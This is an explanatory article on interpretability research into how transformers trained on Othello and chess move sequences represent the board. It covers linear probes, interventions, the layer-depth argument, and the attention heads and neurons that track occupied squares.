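# How transformers trained on Othello and chess moves work out the current board

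## The games, the models and the ways of looking inside them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and other large language models. It takes a sequence of symbols and produces probabilities for the next one. Since 2022, researchers have trained small transformers on lists of moves from board games, especially Othello, and then searched the models' internal numbers for traces of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained only on Othello moves, with no boards or rules in its data, had come to represent the board state, meaning what stands on each of the 64 squares after each move.

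An Othello move list such as "C5, C6, D6, C4" names the squares played but not who owns the discs there or which other discs changed colour. The model has to work these out, and there are two broad ways it could do so. It could start from the board as it stood after the previous move and change a few squares, as a person with a real board does. Or it could rebuild the board at every move from what it has stored about all the earlier moves. Telling which method it uses takes some knowledge of the game and of how a transformer works inside.

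### Othello in four moves

Black and White play Othello on an 8-by-8 grid with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Black goes first. A player must place each disc so that an unbroken run of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The term for this in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* is outflanking. The player must then flip all the outflanked discs, in every direction. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn. Once placed, a disc stays on its square for the rest of the game.

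The Othello-GPT papers name a square by a letter for its row and a number for its column, so C4 lies directly below B4. Chess notation does the reverse. Li and colleagues list Black's possible first moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, so the four centre discs must start with White on D5 and E4 and Black on D4 and E5. The Federation's sample game starts from the mirror image of this position, which matters when comparing a published game with the papers.

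Black opens with C5. White's D5 now lies between C5 and Black's E5 in column 5, so it turns black. White plays C6, and D5 turns white again because it lies on the diagonal between C6 and White's E4. Black plays D6, and D5 turns black again because it lies between D6 and Black's D4 in row D. White then plays C4, which turns C5 white because it lies between C4 and C6 in row C, and D4 white because it lies between C4 and E4 in column 4.

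In the table, B is a black disc, W a white one, and bold marks the discs that the latest move placed or flipped.

| After | C4 | C5 | C6 | D4 | D5 | D6 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | B | W | – | W | B |
| 1. Black C5 | – | **B** | – | B | **B** | – | W | B |
| 2. White C6 | – | B | **W** | B | **W** | – | W | B |
| 3. Black D6 | – | B | W | B | **B** | **B** | W | B |
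| 4. White C4 | **W** | **W** | W | **W** | B | B | W | B |

D5 has changed colour three times in four moves. It ends up black, on a diagonal between two white discs, C6 and E4, but it does not flip, because a disc flips only when the disc just placed is at one end of the run. Its colour therefore depends on the order of the moves around it. A square's last change is the most recent move that placed or flipped a disc there, which is move 3 for D5 and move 4 for C5.

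### Mine and yours

Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Othello-GPT's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. This makes sense for a model that has to predict both players' moves. Black's legal moves on any board are the same as White's would be if every disc were turned over, so one set of rules for legality can serve both players.

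The names vary between papers. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, write "current" and "opponent". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write "mine" and "yours" and treat Black as "mine" at odd timesteps. They count the first move as timestep 0, so this matches the table below, where Black is "mine" after an even number of moves.

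| After | To move | C4 | C5 | C6 | D4 | D5 | D6 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | – | – | – | mine | yours | – | yours | mine |
| 1. Black C5 | White | – | **yours** | – | yours | **yours** | – | mine | yours |
| 2. White C6 | Black | – | mine | **yours** | mine | **yours** | – | yours | mine |
| 3. Black D6 | White | – | yours | mine | yours | **yours** | **yours** | mine | yours |
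| 4. White C4 | Black | **yours** | **yours** | yours | **yours** | mine | mine | yours | mine |

Every bold entry must be "yours", because the discs that a move places or flips belong to the player who just moved, and that player is now the opponent of the one to move.

In this coding, a disc keeps its label when it is flipped, and every other disc already on the board changes its label. Before move 4, C5 and D4 were black and White was to play, so they were "yours". The move turned them white and made it Black's turn, so they are still "yours". E5, which was not flipped, went from "yours" to "mine". Because an unflipped disc's label alternates with each move, its owner can be worked out by counting the moves since the square last changed. The disc is "yours" if the count is even and "mine" if it is odd. D5, for example, last changed at move 3, so it is "mine" after move 4. The rule also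 works for the four starting discs if White's are treated as placed at move 0 and Black's one move earlier. The count goes wrong only when a player forfeits a turn. A model that carried its board over from one move to the next would have to relabel nearly every disc each time.

### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In Othello-GPT each token is a move, given as the name of the square where a player put a disc. A token's place in the sequence is its position, and the model computes a separate column of activations for each position. The column begins as a vector, a list of 512 numbers, that the model has learned for that token. GPT models also add a learned vector for the position, so the same square played at move 10 and at move 11 gives different starting numbers.

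The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and no layer replaces it. Each reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays there for later ones unless some layer cancels it. Within a layer the additions come in two steps:

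x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + (the MLP's output)

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that position and every earlier one. It computes the weights by comparing a "query" vector from the receiving position with a "key" vector from each possible source, and a better match gives a larger weight. A position "attends to" the sources with large weights. The head then takes a "value" vector from each source, which is a fixed linear reading of the residual stream there, and averages these vectors using the weights. It applies one more linear step to the average and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of sources is separable from the choice of what to copy. For example, a head might put all its weight on every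 second move before the current one and copy only which squares those moves took.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and brings in nothing from elsewhere. In Othello-GPT it has 2,048 neurons per layer. A neuron forms a weighted sum of the residual stream, gives an output near zero unless the sum is high enough, and otherwise adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion. This lets it respond to combinations. Nanda examined a neuron in layer 5 that was active mostly when three things held together: one square was empty, the next square along the diagonal was "yours", and the one after that was "mine". Those are the conditions under which the empty square is a legal move. The match was imperfect, since the neuron also slightly raised the model's score for playing on the middle square, which already had a disc on it. (Nanda counts layers from 0, so layer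 5 is the sixth. Li and colleagues number the outputs of the layers from 1.)

Information flows only forwards in the sequence, so the column for move 20 can draw only on moves 1 to 20. This lets the model train on every move of a game at once without the answers appearing in its input. Another restriction matters more for working out the board. A head in the third layer that copies from the previous column gets only what was there after the first two layers. It cannot use the finished board from the top of that column, because the model computes all the columns in parallel, one layer at a time. After the last layer, a linear step turns each column's vector into a score for every possible next token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

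### The Othello and chess models

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT, which has 8 layers with 8 heads each and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that it has 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. Nanda counts 61 in the released version and describes the extra one as a special token for a pass. The input doesn't indicate that C4 is next to B4, because each square is just a numbered token, with A4 the fourth and H6 the fifty-eighth.

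The training set consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves. The model receives the first 59 moves of a game and, at each position, predicts the next one. Because the moves are random, the best the model can do is spread the probability over the legal moves and give the others none. Legality depends on the colours of discs all over the board, so training strongly favours working out the board but not learning good play.

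On games outside its training data, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To check whether memorization could explain this, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. A version they trained on about 140,000 games by human tournament players did worse, with 5.17% illegal predictions. Nanda and colleagues in 2023 and Lee and colleagues in 2026 studied the version trained on random games.

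*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarizes earlier research as a two-step procedure in which the model "first updates its world model of the board state" and then uses it to predict legal moves. There is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but "updates" is doubtful because it assumes that the model computes the new board from the old one.

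For chess the main models are those of Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. There are two, with 8 and 16 layers and 25 and 50 million parameters. Each has 8 heads per layer and the same width as Othello-GPT. Their data came from people: 16 million games from the public database of the website Lichess. The input is ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", cut into single characters. The vocabulary is 32 characters and the longest input 1,023. One move therefore takes up several positions, and the notation usually leaves out where a piece came from. "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, and finding the square it left requires the board. (Chess players also call an arrangement of pieces a "position". The word for that here is "board".)

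These models learned some skill at chess as well as the rules, because the players in their training games were trying to win. The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger 99.8%. Against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, the smaller model won 46% of its games and the larger 64%. Karvonen also compared 100 of the games with the training data, and by the tenth turn none of them matched any training game.

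### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train, after the model is finished, to read some property off its activations. To probe for the board state, they run the model on many games, save the residual stream vectors from one layer, and label each vector with the true board at that move. For every square, the probe learns three lists of 512 weights, one each for "empty", "mine" and "yours". Multiplying a list by the vector, number by number, and adding the products gives a score, and the highest of the three scores is the probe's prediction. That makes 64 × 3 = 192 lists, each of which can be pictured as a direction in the space of activations. Karvonen's chess probes choose among 13 possibilities per square, the six kinds of piece for each side and an empty square. To use the mine/yours coding, he trained one set of probes for White's moves and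 another for Black's. Researchers keep the probes simple on purpose. Nanda points out that a powerful enough probe could pick up the list of moves from the activations and compute the board by itself, so its success would reveal little about the model. A weighted sum cannot do that, so when a linear probe succeeds, the model has already done most of the computation.

An intervention changes the activations in the middle of a run and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The most common form adds a multiple of a probe direction to the residual stream at the latest position, x' = x + αw, where w is, say, the "mine" direction for one square and α sets the strength of the edit. Researchers usually repeat the edit at several layers in a row, because later layers can restore the original value from information that a single edit did not reach. In the game above, after Black's C5, White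 can legally play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter pushes D5 from "yours" to "mine", as though that disc were white. On the altered board C6 is no longer legal, C4 and E6 still are, and B5, D3 and F5 become legal. If the model uses the representation found by the probe to pick its moves, its probabilities should shift to match, even though the moves in its input are unchanged. Lee and colleagues count a move as predicted if the model gives it more than 1% probability, then add the number of illegal moves predicted to the number of legal moves missed. A model unaffected by the edit would make four errors here, predicting C6 and missing B5, D3 and F5.

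## Carrying the board forward or rebuilding it from the moves

Write s(t) for the board after move t, and m(t) for the move itself. People playing Othello at a table carry the board forward. The next board depends only on the current one and the latest move:

s(t) = f(s(t−1), m(t))

The function f is the rulebook: put a disc on the square m(t), then flip every disc it outflanks. Rebuilding gets the board from the whole list of moves:

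s(t) = g(m(1), m(2), ..., m(t))

Both equations are true of Othello. Applying f once for each move from the opening board gives a result that depends only on the moves, so a function g always exists. Finding s(t) in a model's activations is therefore consistent with either equation. The two equations compete only as claims about how the column for move t comes to hold the board. If the model carries the board forward, that column takes a representation of s(t−1) from the column before it and applies one move, and everything older matters only through that stored board. If the model rebuilds the board, the column collects separate information from many earlier columns, such as which square each move filled and which discs it flipped, and combines it.

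### Storing, reading and computing

A transformer computes the column for move 7 once, and later moves can't change it because information flows only forwards. Software that runs transformers keeps the keys and values of old columns in memory so that new columns can read them. Rebuilding the board therefore doesn't require replaying the game from move 1 every time. In both accounts, the model reuses earlier work. The accounts differ in whether it reuses a complete board or a set of records about single moves.

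Othello-GPT predicts a legal move at every position, so column 19 has to work out the board after move 19 to make its own prediction. Column 20 could read that board, but a head that attends to position 19 may copy only the square played there. If column 20 gets only the squares played, it has to rebuild the board from the moves.

| | Earlier columns hold | Column t reads | Column t computes |
|---|---|---|---|
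| Carrying forward | the board after move t−1 | that board, from position t−1 | the effect of one move |
| Rebuilding from bare moves | the square each move filled | all the squares, with their order | every flip that matters |
| Rebuilding from records | each move's square and its flips | the records for each square | which record is the latest |

A model with a single layer can only rebuild the board from the moves, since its attention heads receive only the starting vectors for the token and its place in the sequence from earlier positions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that Othello models with one layer and one attention head can still play, and that their activations hold linearly readable information about the board. Some of the board must therefore be available without carrying an earlier one forward. That could be well short of the full board,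 since the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, and this alone rules out most illegal moves.

### The argument from depth

The main argument against carrying forward has three premises.

1. Layer l at position t can read only what the layers below it have produced, at positions up to t.
2. To work out s(t), the model needs s(t−1) in finished form.
3. One layer can apply only one move.

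If the model computes each board from the previous one, the board after move t, s(t), has to be computed at least one layer later than s(t−1). The board after move 1 could be ready after the first layer and the board after move 2 after the second, but the board after move 60 would need 60 layers. Othello-GPT has 8, and within those it also has to work out the legal moves from the board. Even on a 6-by-6 board, where a full game has 32 moves, the model would need about 31 layers to have the board ready before the final move.

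Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT records which discs each move flips. Flips are the difference between one board and the next, but they argued that the model does not add up these differences one move at a time. They wrote that "transformer models do not make recursive computations", and noted that doing so would take as many layers as the longest game has moves. Their probe results are also evidence against strict carrying. If each layer added one move, only the first four boards of a game would be complete after four layers, yet by layer 4 their probes classified 99% of squares correctly over whole games.

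D5, which the first three moves of the example game all flip, shows where the dependence comes from.

| Board after | D5 | What decides it | Earliest layer if the model strictly carries the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white | the rules | none needed |
| 1. Black C5 | black | D5 was white and E5 black | 1 |
| 2. White C6 | white | D5 was black and E4 white | 2 |
| 3. Black D6 | black | D5 was white and D4 black | 3 |
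| 4. White C4 | black | E6 is empty, so C4 does not outflank D5 | 4 |

Each flip depends on the colour the previous flip left. Only the last row is easy to work out, because a model can determine from the list of moves that E6 is empty.

A reader's comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post by Karvonen and others, argues that the model can't have a single component dedicated to working out exactly which discs a move flips. That component would need to know who owned the discs before the move, which depends on what it decided at earlier moves. But a component at one depth in the network can't take its own past outputs as input.

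### Ways round the limit

The limit on what a layer can read holds for these models even when one plays move by move and column 19 is complete before move 20 is chosen, because no connection runs from the top of one column to the bottom of the next. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) survey designs that add one in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. They also conclude that the limit remains in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, because the state still moves up at least one layer with each step. Some language models get around the limit by writing intermediate results as text, which their bottom layer can then read. Othello-GPT can't write down a board this way because its only tokens are squares and perhaps a pass.

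The premise that an update needs a finished board is much weaker. The same commenter argues that the information a column reads about the past has to be "only partway computed", and that for Othello-GPT this seems to mean "probably true based on heuristics, but not necessarily true."

A simple rule can estimate which discs a move flips from the occupied squares alone. In each of the eight directions from the square just played, it takes the unbroken run of discs, whatever their colours, and counts all but the farthest as flipped. Every column can apply the rule at once, without waiting for any other column's board. The rule never misses a flip, because the disc that closes off the outflanked discs must also be in the run, but it can count discs as flipped that were not.

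In the four-move game the rule makes no mistakes. It flips D5 at moves 1, 2 and 3, and C5 and D4 at move 4. Suppose Black now plays B4, which is legal because C5 lies between B4 and Black's D6. The rule correctly flips C5, but it also flips C4 and D4, because C4, D4 and E4 form a run below the new disc. E4 is white, so Black has not outflanked anything in that direction. Column 5 can fix this by getting the colour of E4 from the rough board in column 4, which happens to be correct. Two rounds of work are enough for five moves, where strict carrying needs five rounds.

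In each further round, every column would again read the previous column's board from the last round and apply the real rules to it. After k rounds, the first k boards are certain to be right, and later boards are right wherever the guesses they were built on were right. This still carries the board forward from column to column, but the depth argument doesn't rule it out.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes something similar to this rule in Othello-GPT's early layers, though nobody has shown that the model uses the rule itself. If the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This heuristic doesn't depend on who owned the discs, so it sometimes applies when it shouldn't, and on those boards the model doesn't get the squares right until later layers.

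A layer may also be able to process more than one move. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this on a simpler task. The input is a list of rearrangements of three or five objects, and after each one the model has to give their current order. A model could apply the rearrangements one by one, with the order after step t appearing at layer t. It could also combine neighbouring rearrangements first. The first layer would merge each rearrangement with the one before it, the second would merge pairs into fours, the third would merge fours into eights, and so on, so that seven layers would cover 128 steps. This works because rearranging is associative, so doing a, b, c and d in turn gives the same result as combining a with b and c with d, then applying the two combined rearrangements in order.

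Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, trained language models on 90% of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their tests used Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. The accuracy of linear probes for the current order rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected from doubling. If the models had worked step by step, accuracy would have risen linearly.

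The second test changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then copied activations from the unchanged run into the changed one, covering longer and longer stretches from the start of the sequence. This shows which positions still matter at a given depth. In deeper layers, the model ignored exponentially longer stretches at the start, because later positions already contained the information from them. The tests found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

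Some of the trained models also used a shortcut. Any rearrangement amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, and whether the total so far is even or odd depends only on the number of odd rearrangements. These models computed whether the total was even or odd in their early layers, with attention heads that looked mainly at the odd rearrangements, and used doubling for the rest. They did worse on long sequences than models that used doubling alone.

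Six doublings would cover a 60-move game, so Othello-GPT has enough layers. But the layers in between would have to represent the combined effects of several moves, which is difficult in Othello. Any two rearrangements of five objects combine into one of only 120 possible rearrangements, whereas the effect of an Othello move depends on the board. If there is a black disc on D5, "White plays C4" flips it when E6 is white and leaves it alone when E6 is empty. Describing the combined effect of two such moves means specifying the result for every board they might start from, and the number of cases multiplies as more moves are combined.

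Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that a number of layers proportional to log n is both necessary and sufficient for certain problems of size n, including matching a string of length n against a fixed pattern. They note that the proofs show a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The probe results on Othello-GPT also don't look much like doubling. If the model merged moves into pairs and then fours, its early layers would hold the combined effect of only the last few moves, and probes couldn't read the full board until later layers had combined longer sequences. But the probes of Nanda and colleagues read over 90% of squares correctly at the earliest layer they tested.

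### Updates that collapse into one step

For some update rules, a model can compute the current state without working through the moves one at a time. Mozer and colleagues describe cases in which the whole nested calculation, f(... f(f(s(0), x(1)), x(2)) ..., x(t)), equals a function g that a single transformer layer can compute. Finding the occupied squares in Othello is an example. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it is one of the four in the centre or appears anywhere in the list of moves, regardless of their order.

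Larger language models seem to use this kind of solution even where it doesn't quite fit. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts that describe the objects in seven numbered boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and end with a question about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes on the last word before the answer detected whether an object was in that box with close to 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% on the objects the text mentioned. The model had not kept a full record of the boxes' contents as it processed the text.

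Once the model had identified which box mattered, it gathered the relevant parts of the text in parallel rather than going through the changes one by one in its layers. Probes did not find the earlier contents of the box at lower layers than the final contents, as they should have if the model had worked step by step. To handle removals, it marked the removed object in a way that suppressed that object everywhere, which led to predictable mistakes.

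Tang and colleagues suspect that their result differs from the one on rearrangements because their texts name the objects that each operation affects. An Othello move names only the square it fills, not the discs it flips. Othello-GPT also needs the legal moves, and so most of the board, at every position, not just to answer a question at the end.

The rule for finding a disc's owner by counting the moves since its square last changed also works in one step. For a square q that has a disc on it after move t, write that last change as

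τ(q, t) = the largest j ≤ t such that move j placed or flipped a disc on q

with τ = 0 for White's starting discs and τ = −1 for Black's until a move flips them. Then

the disc on q is "yours" if t − τ(q, t) is even, and "mine" if it is odd.

This formula is less sensitive to errors than another one-step method, which counts a disc's flips. D5 started white and flipped three times, so it is black. A model that missed the flip at move 1 would count two flips and get white, and D5 would stay wrong for the rest of the game unless a second mistake cancelled the first. The last-change rule needs only the most recent change, so missing the flip at move 1 does no harm once the model has registered the one at move 3.

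This method also suits attention. Suppose each column already holds a record of the discs that its own move flipped. Then the last change to a square is in the latest record that includes that square. An attention head can reach that record in one step, however many moves ago it was made, so no board has to pass from column to column.

But computing those records brings the recursion back. Move 3 flipped D5 only because D5 was white and D4 black just before it. So to establish that D5 last changed at move 3, the model needs the owner of D5 after move 2, which is the same problem one move earlier. In symbols, s(t) depends on the flips at moves 1 to t, and the flips at move t depend on s(t−1) and m(t). The formula makes the flips easy to combine once they are known, but finding them takes as much depth as before. The model can avoid the full depth only by working out the flips from incomplete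 boards, as in the example with B4. Nanda and colleagues called the flipped feature "a hint for the rest of the board circuit", and it could plausibly be the record that later columns look up.

### Between the two accounts

A model that worked this way would do some of both. At column 20, it could use a provisional version of the board after move 19 to decide which discs move 20 flips, then get the owner of every other disc from records spread across the whole game. It would find the flips by carrying the board forward and get most of the final board by rebuilding it.

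A model could also combine the two methods in other ways. In the mine/yours coding, a disc that doesn't flip has the same label at every second position, so column 20 could copy much of its board from column 18 and correct for two moves. The first few boards of a game take few layers to compute, so later columns could start from one of them and process only the moves after it. A model might also use different methods for different squares, looking up the move that filled a corner, since a corner disc never flips, and using more computation for the centre.

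Inspecting neurons one at a time may not reveal which of these a model does. Another comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* compares Othello-GPT with a standard circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps. Each part of the circuit performs a simple logical operation, and looking at the parts separately would show no sign of addition. The local rules in Othello-GPT could similarly combine to carry out a neat algorithm in parallel, or they could be a collection of rules with no such algorithm behind them.

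A more direct test is to replace what a column has stored and see what the model does next. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this kind of test on models that count. Each sequence contains between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger, and the model has to produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. Grant and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update a single state vector at every step, h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)), and so carry information forward by design. In the version of the task with separate demonstration and response tokens, these networks held a count that went up during the demonstration and down during the response. Copying the count from one sequence into another made the network stop at the point that matched the new count.

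They also trained transformers with two layers and one attention head, and proved a version of the depth argument for them. A running state needs a new attention layer for each step, so two layers can't carry a count through a long sequence. To check, they replaced the model's activations at the latest position after the first layer with those from a different sequence. If those activations had held the running count, the model would have continued as if it were in the other sequence. Instead, it continued with the original sequence in 96.4% of trials, and in 94.9% of trials in a variant with filler tokens, which stop the model from using a token's position as a stand-in for the count.

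These transformers did something closer to adding up the whole sequence again at each step, with each demonstration token worth +1 and each response token worth −1. When Grant and colleagues edited the part of the activations that seemed to hold these values, the output changed as predicted in 80% of trials on the basic task and 93.5% on the variant with filler tokens.

Grant and colleagues therefore have a clear case of trained transformers rebuilding a count from the sequence. Counting suits rebuilding because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Order doesn't affect which squares are occupied in Othello either, but it does affect which discs are flipped. Othello-GPT also has four times as many layers as those transformers to work out the flips, so it could carry part of the board forward.

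## The "played" feature and the occupied squares

Researchers understand how Othello-GPT works out which squares are empty better than they understand the rest of its board. A square stays occupied once a player fills it, so the model only has to look back over the moves, regardless of their order, and attention can do this in one step.

### From a move to "not empty"

Every column starts with the learned vector for its own move, so in the four-move example game column 1 holds "C5" before any layer has run. This is the simplest form of the played feature, a direction in the activations that records which square a move filled. Column 4 needs the same information about moves 1 to 3, and the attention heads in the first layer can copy it. Nanda and colleagues wrote what head h copies from a move m as

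PLAYED_h(m) = Emb[m] · V_h · O_h

Emb[m] is the starting vector for the move, V_h is the matrix the head uses to read a value from it, and O_h is the matrix that writes the result into the residual stream of the receiving column. All three are fixed after training, so PLAYED_h(C5) is the same vector in every game. Leaving aside the position vectors and a rescaling step, the first attention layer adds this to column t:

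Σ_h Σ_(j ≤ t) A_h(t, j) · PLAYED_h(m(j))

Here A_h(t, j) is the weight that head h at position t gives to position j. The weighted sum has one term per head for each move so far. If PLAYED_h(C5) points opposite to a linear probe's direction for "C5 is empty", and the vectors for other moves are nearly orthogonal to that direction, then the probe's score for "C5 is empty" falls when C5 has been played and barely changes otherwise.

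Nanda and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Over the 60 playable squares, the average similarity between a square's PLAYED vector and its "empty" direction was −0.862. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives about 0.035 as the typical absolute similarity between two random directions in 512 dimensions. The formula Nanda and colleagues used takes the maximum over the first layer's eight heads. Read literally, that picks the head whose vector is least opposed to "empty", so the other heads' vectors would be even more opposed, but Nanda and colleagues may have meant the most opposed head.

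They also measured how well the probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones in 1,000 games, before and after this step. Before the first attention layer, it was right 76.8% of the time. This is well above 50%, presumably because the starting vector already gives the latest move and the number of moves so far, and squares near the centre tend to fill before the edges. After the attention heads and before the first MLP, it was right 98.9% of the time, which means it got less than one square wrong per board on average.

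This timing is strong evidence that the model rebuilds the set of occupied squares at every position from the moves alone, without using the previous board. At the first attention layer, column 39 has no set of occupied squares for column 40 to copy, so column 40 has to gather the moves from all the earlier columns. Column 41 has to gather them all again.

The cosine similarity comes from the model's weights alone, so Nanda and colleagues also looked at what the heads do during a game. They chose a move, such as A4, and built two sets of partial games (N = 4,569). The "clean" games all included A4. In the "corrupt" games, they replaced A4 with another move while keeping every game legal. They projected each first-layer head's output onto the "A4 is empty" direction and compared the two sets. The heads whose outputs differed between the sets depended on who had played A4, because some heads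 attend only to one player's moves and some only to the other's.

This test measures the heads with a probe, but an intervention can test the model's predictions directly. Nanda and colleagues "erased" a disc by adding the "empty" direction for its square to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.73 to 0.02, which shows that the model uses this direction to choose moves.

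### The latest move and the ones before it

A column starts with its own move but has to get the others from earlier columns, and the model handles the two cases differently. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note on the 8-by-8 model, traces both through a test set of 50 games. It starts with one game in which a player fills B3 at move 30. By the end of the first layer, the score for "B3 is empty" is high before that move and low from then on. The low score comes from the starting vector and the MLP at move 30, and from the attention heads at every later move.

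Within the MLP, nearly all of the effect at move 30 comes from one neuron, number 1442 of 2,048. Across the 50 games, it pushes against "B3 is empty" only when B3 is the latest move. A different neuron does this for B5, and the note reports one such "move detector" for each of the 60 playable squares. To qualify, a neuron had to push against "empty" more than 100 times as strongly as the layer's average and make no large contribution at any other point in the game. The search used a single game, followed by a check by hand that the same neurons matched the same squares in about 20 others. The starting vector for the move switches the detector on, with almost no help from attention.

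It isn't clear why the model has these neurons. The starting vector already identifies the latest move, so training could have aligned it with "not empty". The note suggests that the model has spare capacity and stores the information twice. Or the model may need to represent "just played" and "occupied" separately. To work out which discs a move flips, it has to distinguish the square just filled from the other occupied squares, and a vector that meant only "occupied" would lose that distinction.

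For earlier moves, the information comes through attention. At move 31, one move after B3 was played, the largest contribution against "B3 is empty" comes from head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2, both counted from 0). Splitting that head's output by source shows that nearly all of it comes from position 30, where B3 was the move. At move 32, head 0.3 plays the same role by attending two positions back. Head 0.2 always reads the previous position, but in layer 0 the only information available there is the previous move, so the head cannot carry forward a computed board.

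*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* does not trace moves from three or more positions back, and offers a conjecture based on two observations. The first is that all eight heads in the layer convert a move's vector into a push against "empty" for that square, whichever position they attend to. The second is that some heads spread their attention widely enough to reach old moves. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 attend to every move an odd number of steps back, and head 0.6 to every move an even number of steps back. Nanda and colleagues, who number the heads from 1, divide them the same way, with heads 1, 3 and 8 in one group and 4 and 7 in the other. (The note's closing summary lists head 0.5 in place of 0.6, which looks like a slip.)

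The conjecture is probably right, since 98.9% accuracy over whole games would be impossible if the first layer picked up only the last two moves. Old moves should give a weaker signal, though. A head's weights add up to 1, so a head that spreads them evenly over 20 moves copies each at a twentieth of full strength. That may be why the reading for B3 becomes clearer in later layers.

### A later head that checks one square

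A 2025 study of a smaller model found an attention head that repeats this lookup for a single square. The model plays Othello on a 6-by-6 board with 32 playable squares. It has 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and 6 million parameters, and its top prediction is legal 99.97% of the time. In this model too, a linear probe can identify the empty squares almost perfectly right after the first attention layer.

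The researcher began with two very accurate probes, one for the squares that are empty now and one for those that were empty a move ago. A column that has looked up all the moves can produce either answer, so the second probe's accuracy doesn't show that each column receives the previous board. The two sets of squares differ only by the latest move, so subtracting one probe's directions from the other's gives a "played" feature. When the researcher applied this feature to the model's starting vectors, it picked out the right square for each move. A probe the researcher then trained directly on the latest move was accurate at every layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also uses probes for the square just played, on the original 8-by-8 model.

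The next step was to find which heads write along the "empty" directions. Over 200 games, the first-layer heads were fairly active, as expected. The most active head of all was in the third layer, head 2.5, and more than half of the variation in its output lay along the direction for one square, D5. (This is D5 on the smaller board, which isn't one of the starting squares.) The head's weights amount to a simple rule:

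| Has anyone played D5? | Head 2.5 attends mostly to | It writes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | the position where D5 was the move | "D5 is not empty" |
| No | the first position in the game | "D5 is empty" |

The second row is needed because a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when D5 isn't in the list. The first position works well for this because D5 is never a legal opening move in this version of the game. The original Othello-GPT may use its first position in a similar way. Cao and colleagues found that the vector there has a length of about 300, against about 23 at every other position, and they describe it as an attention sink, a position where heads put weight that isn't needed elsewhere. The reading of head 2.5 is weakened by the fact that the expected pattern appeared only after the researcher scaled up the first-position direction tenfold.

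The head's purpose is unclear, because the model already computes whether D5 is empty two layers earlier and the researcher found no reason for it to do so again. An obvious test would be to switch the head off and measure the effect on the model's predictions, but the researcher left this for later. The head may also do something else, since a good part of its output lies outside the D5 direction. The "D5 is empty" output may be a by-product. Heads in the last layer also write along the "empty" directions, which the researcher attributed to overlap, because the direction for "A1 is empty" is close to the one that raises the score for playing A1. Or the head may be redundant, like the move detectors, in which case it is an example of how a later layer could undo an edit made in an earlier one.

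### Where the lookup falls short

The method works only because discs stay where players put them. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on mixtures of Othello and variants with other rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost discs of an outflanked run, so the same moves lead to different colours but fill the same squares. In a model trained on both games, the "empty" directions for the two games were nearly identical. Another variant removes outflanked discs instead of flipping them, so a square can become empty again. Knowing which squares players have used is then not enough to tell which are occupied, because the order of moves also matters, as it does for colours. Probes could still read the empty squares in models trained on that game. How the models compute them is an open question, because the circuit that Chawla and colleagues traced is for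 telling two games apart.

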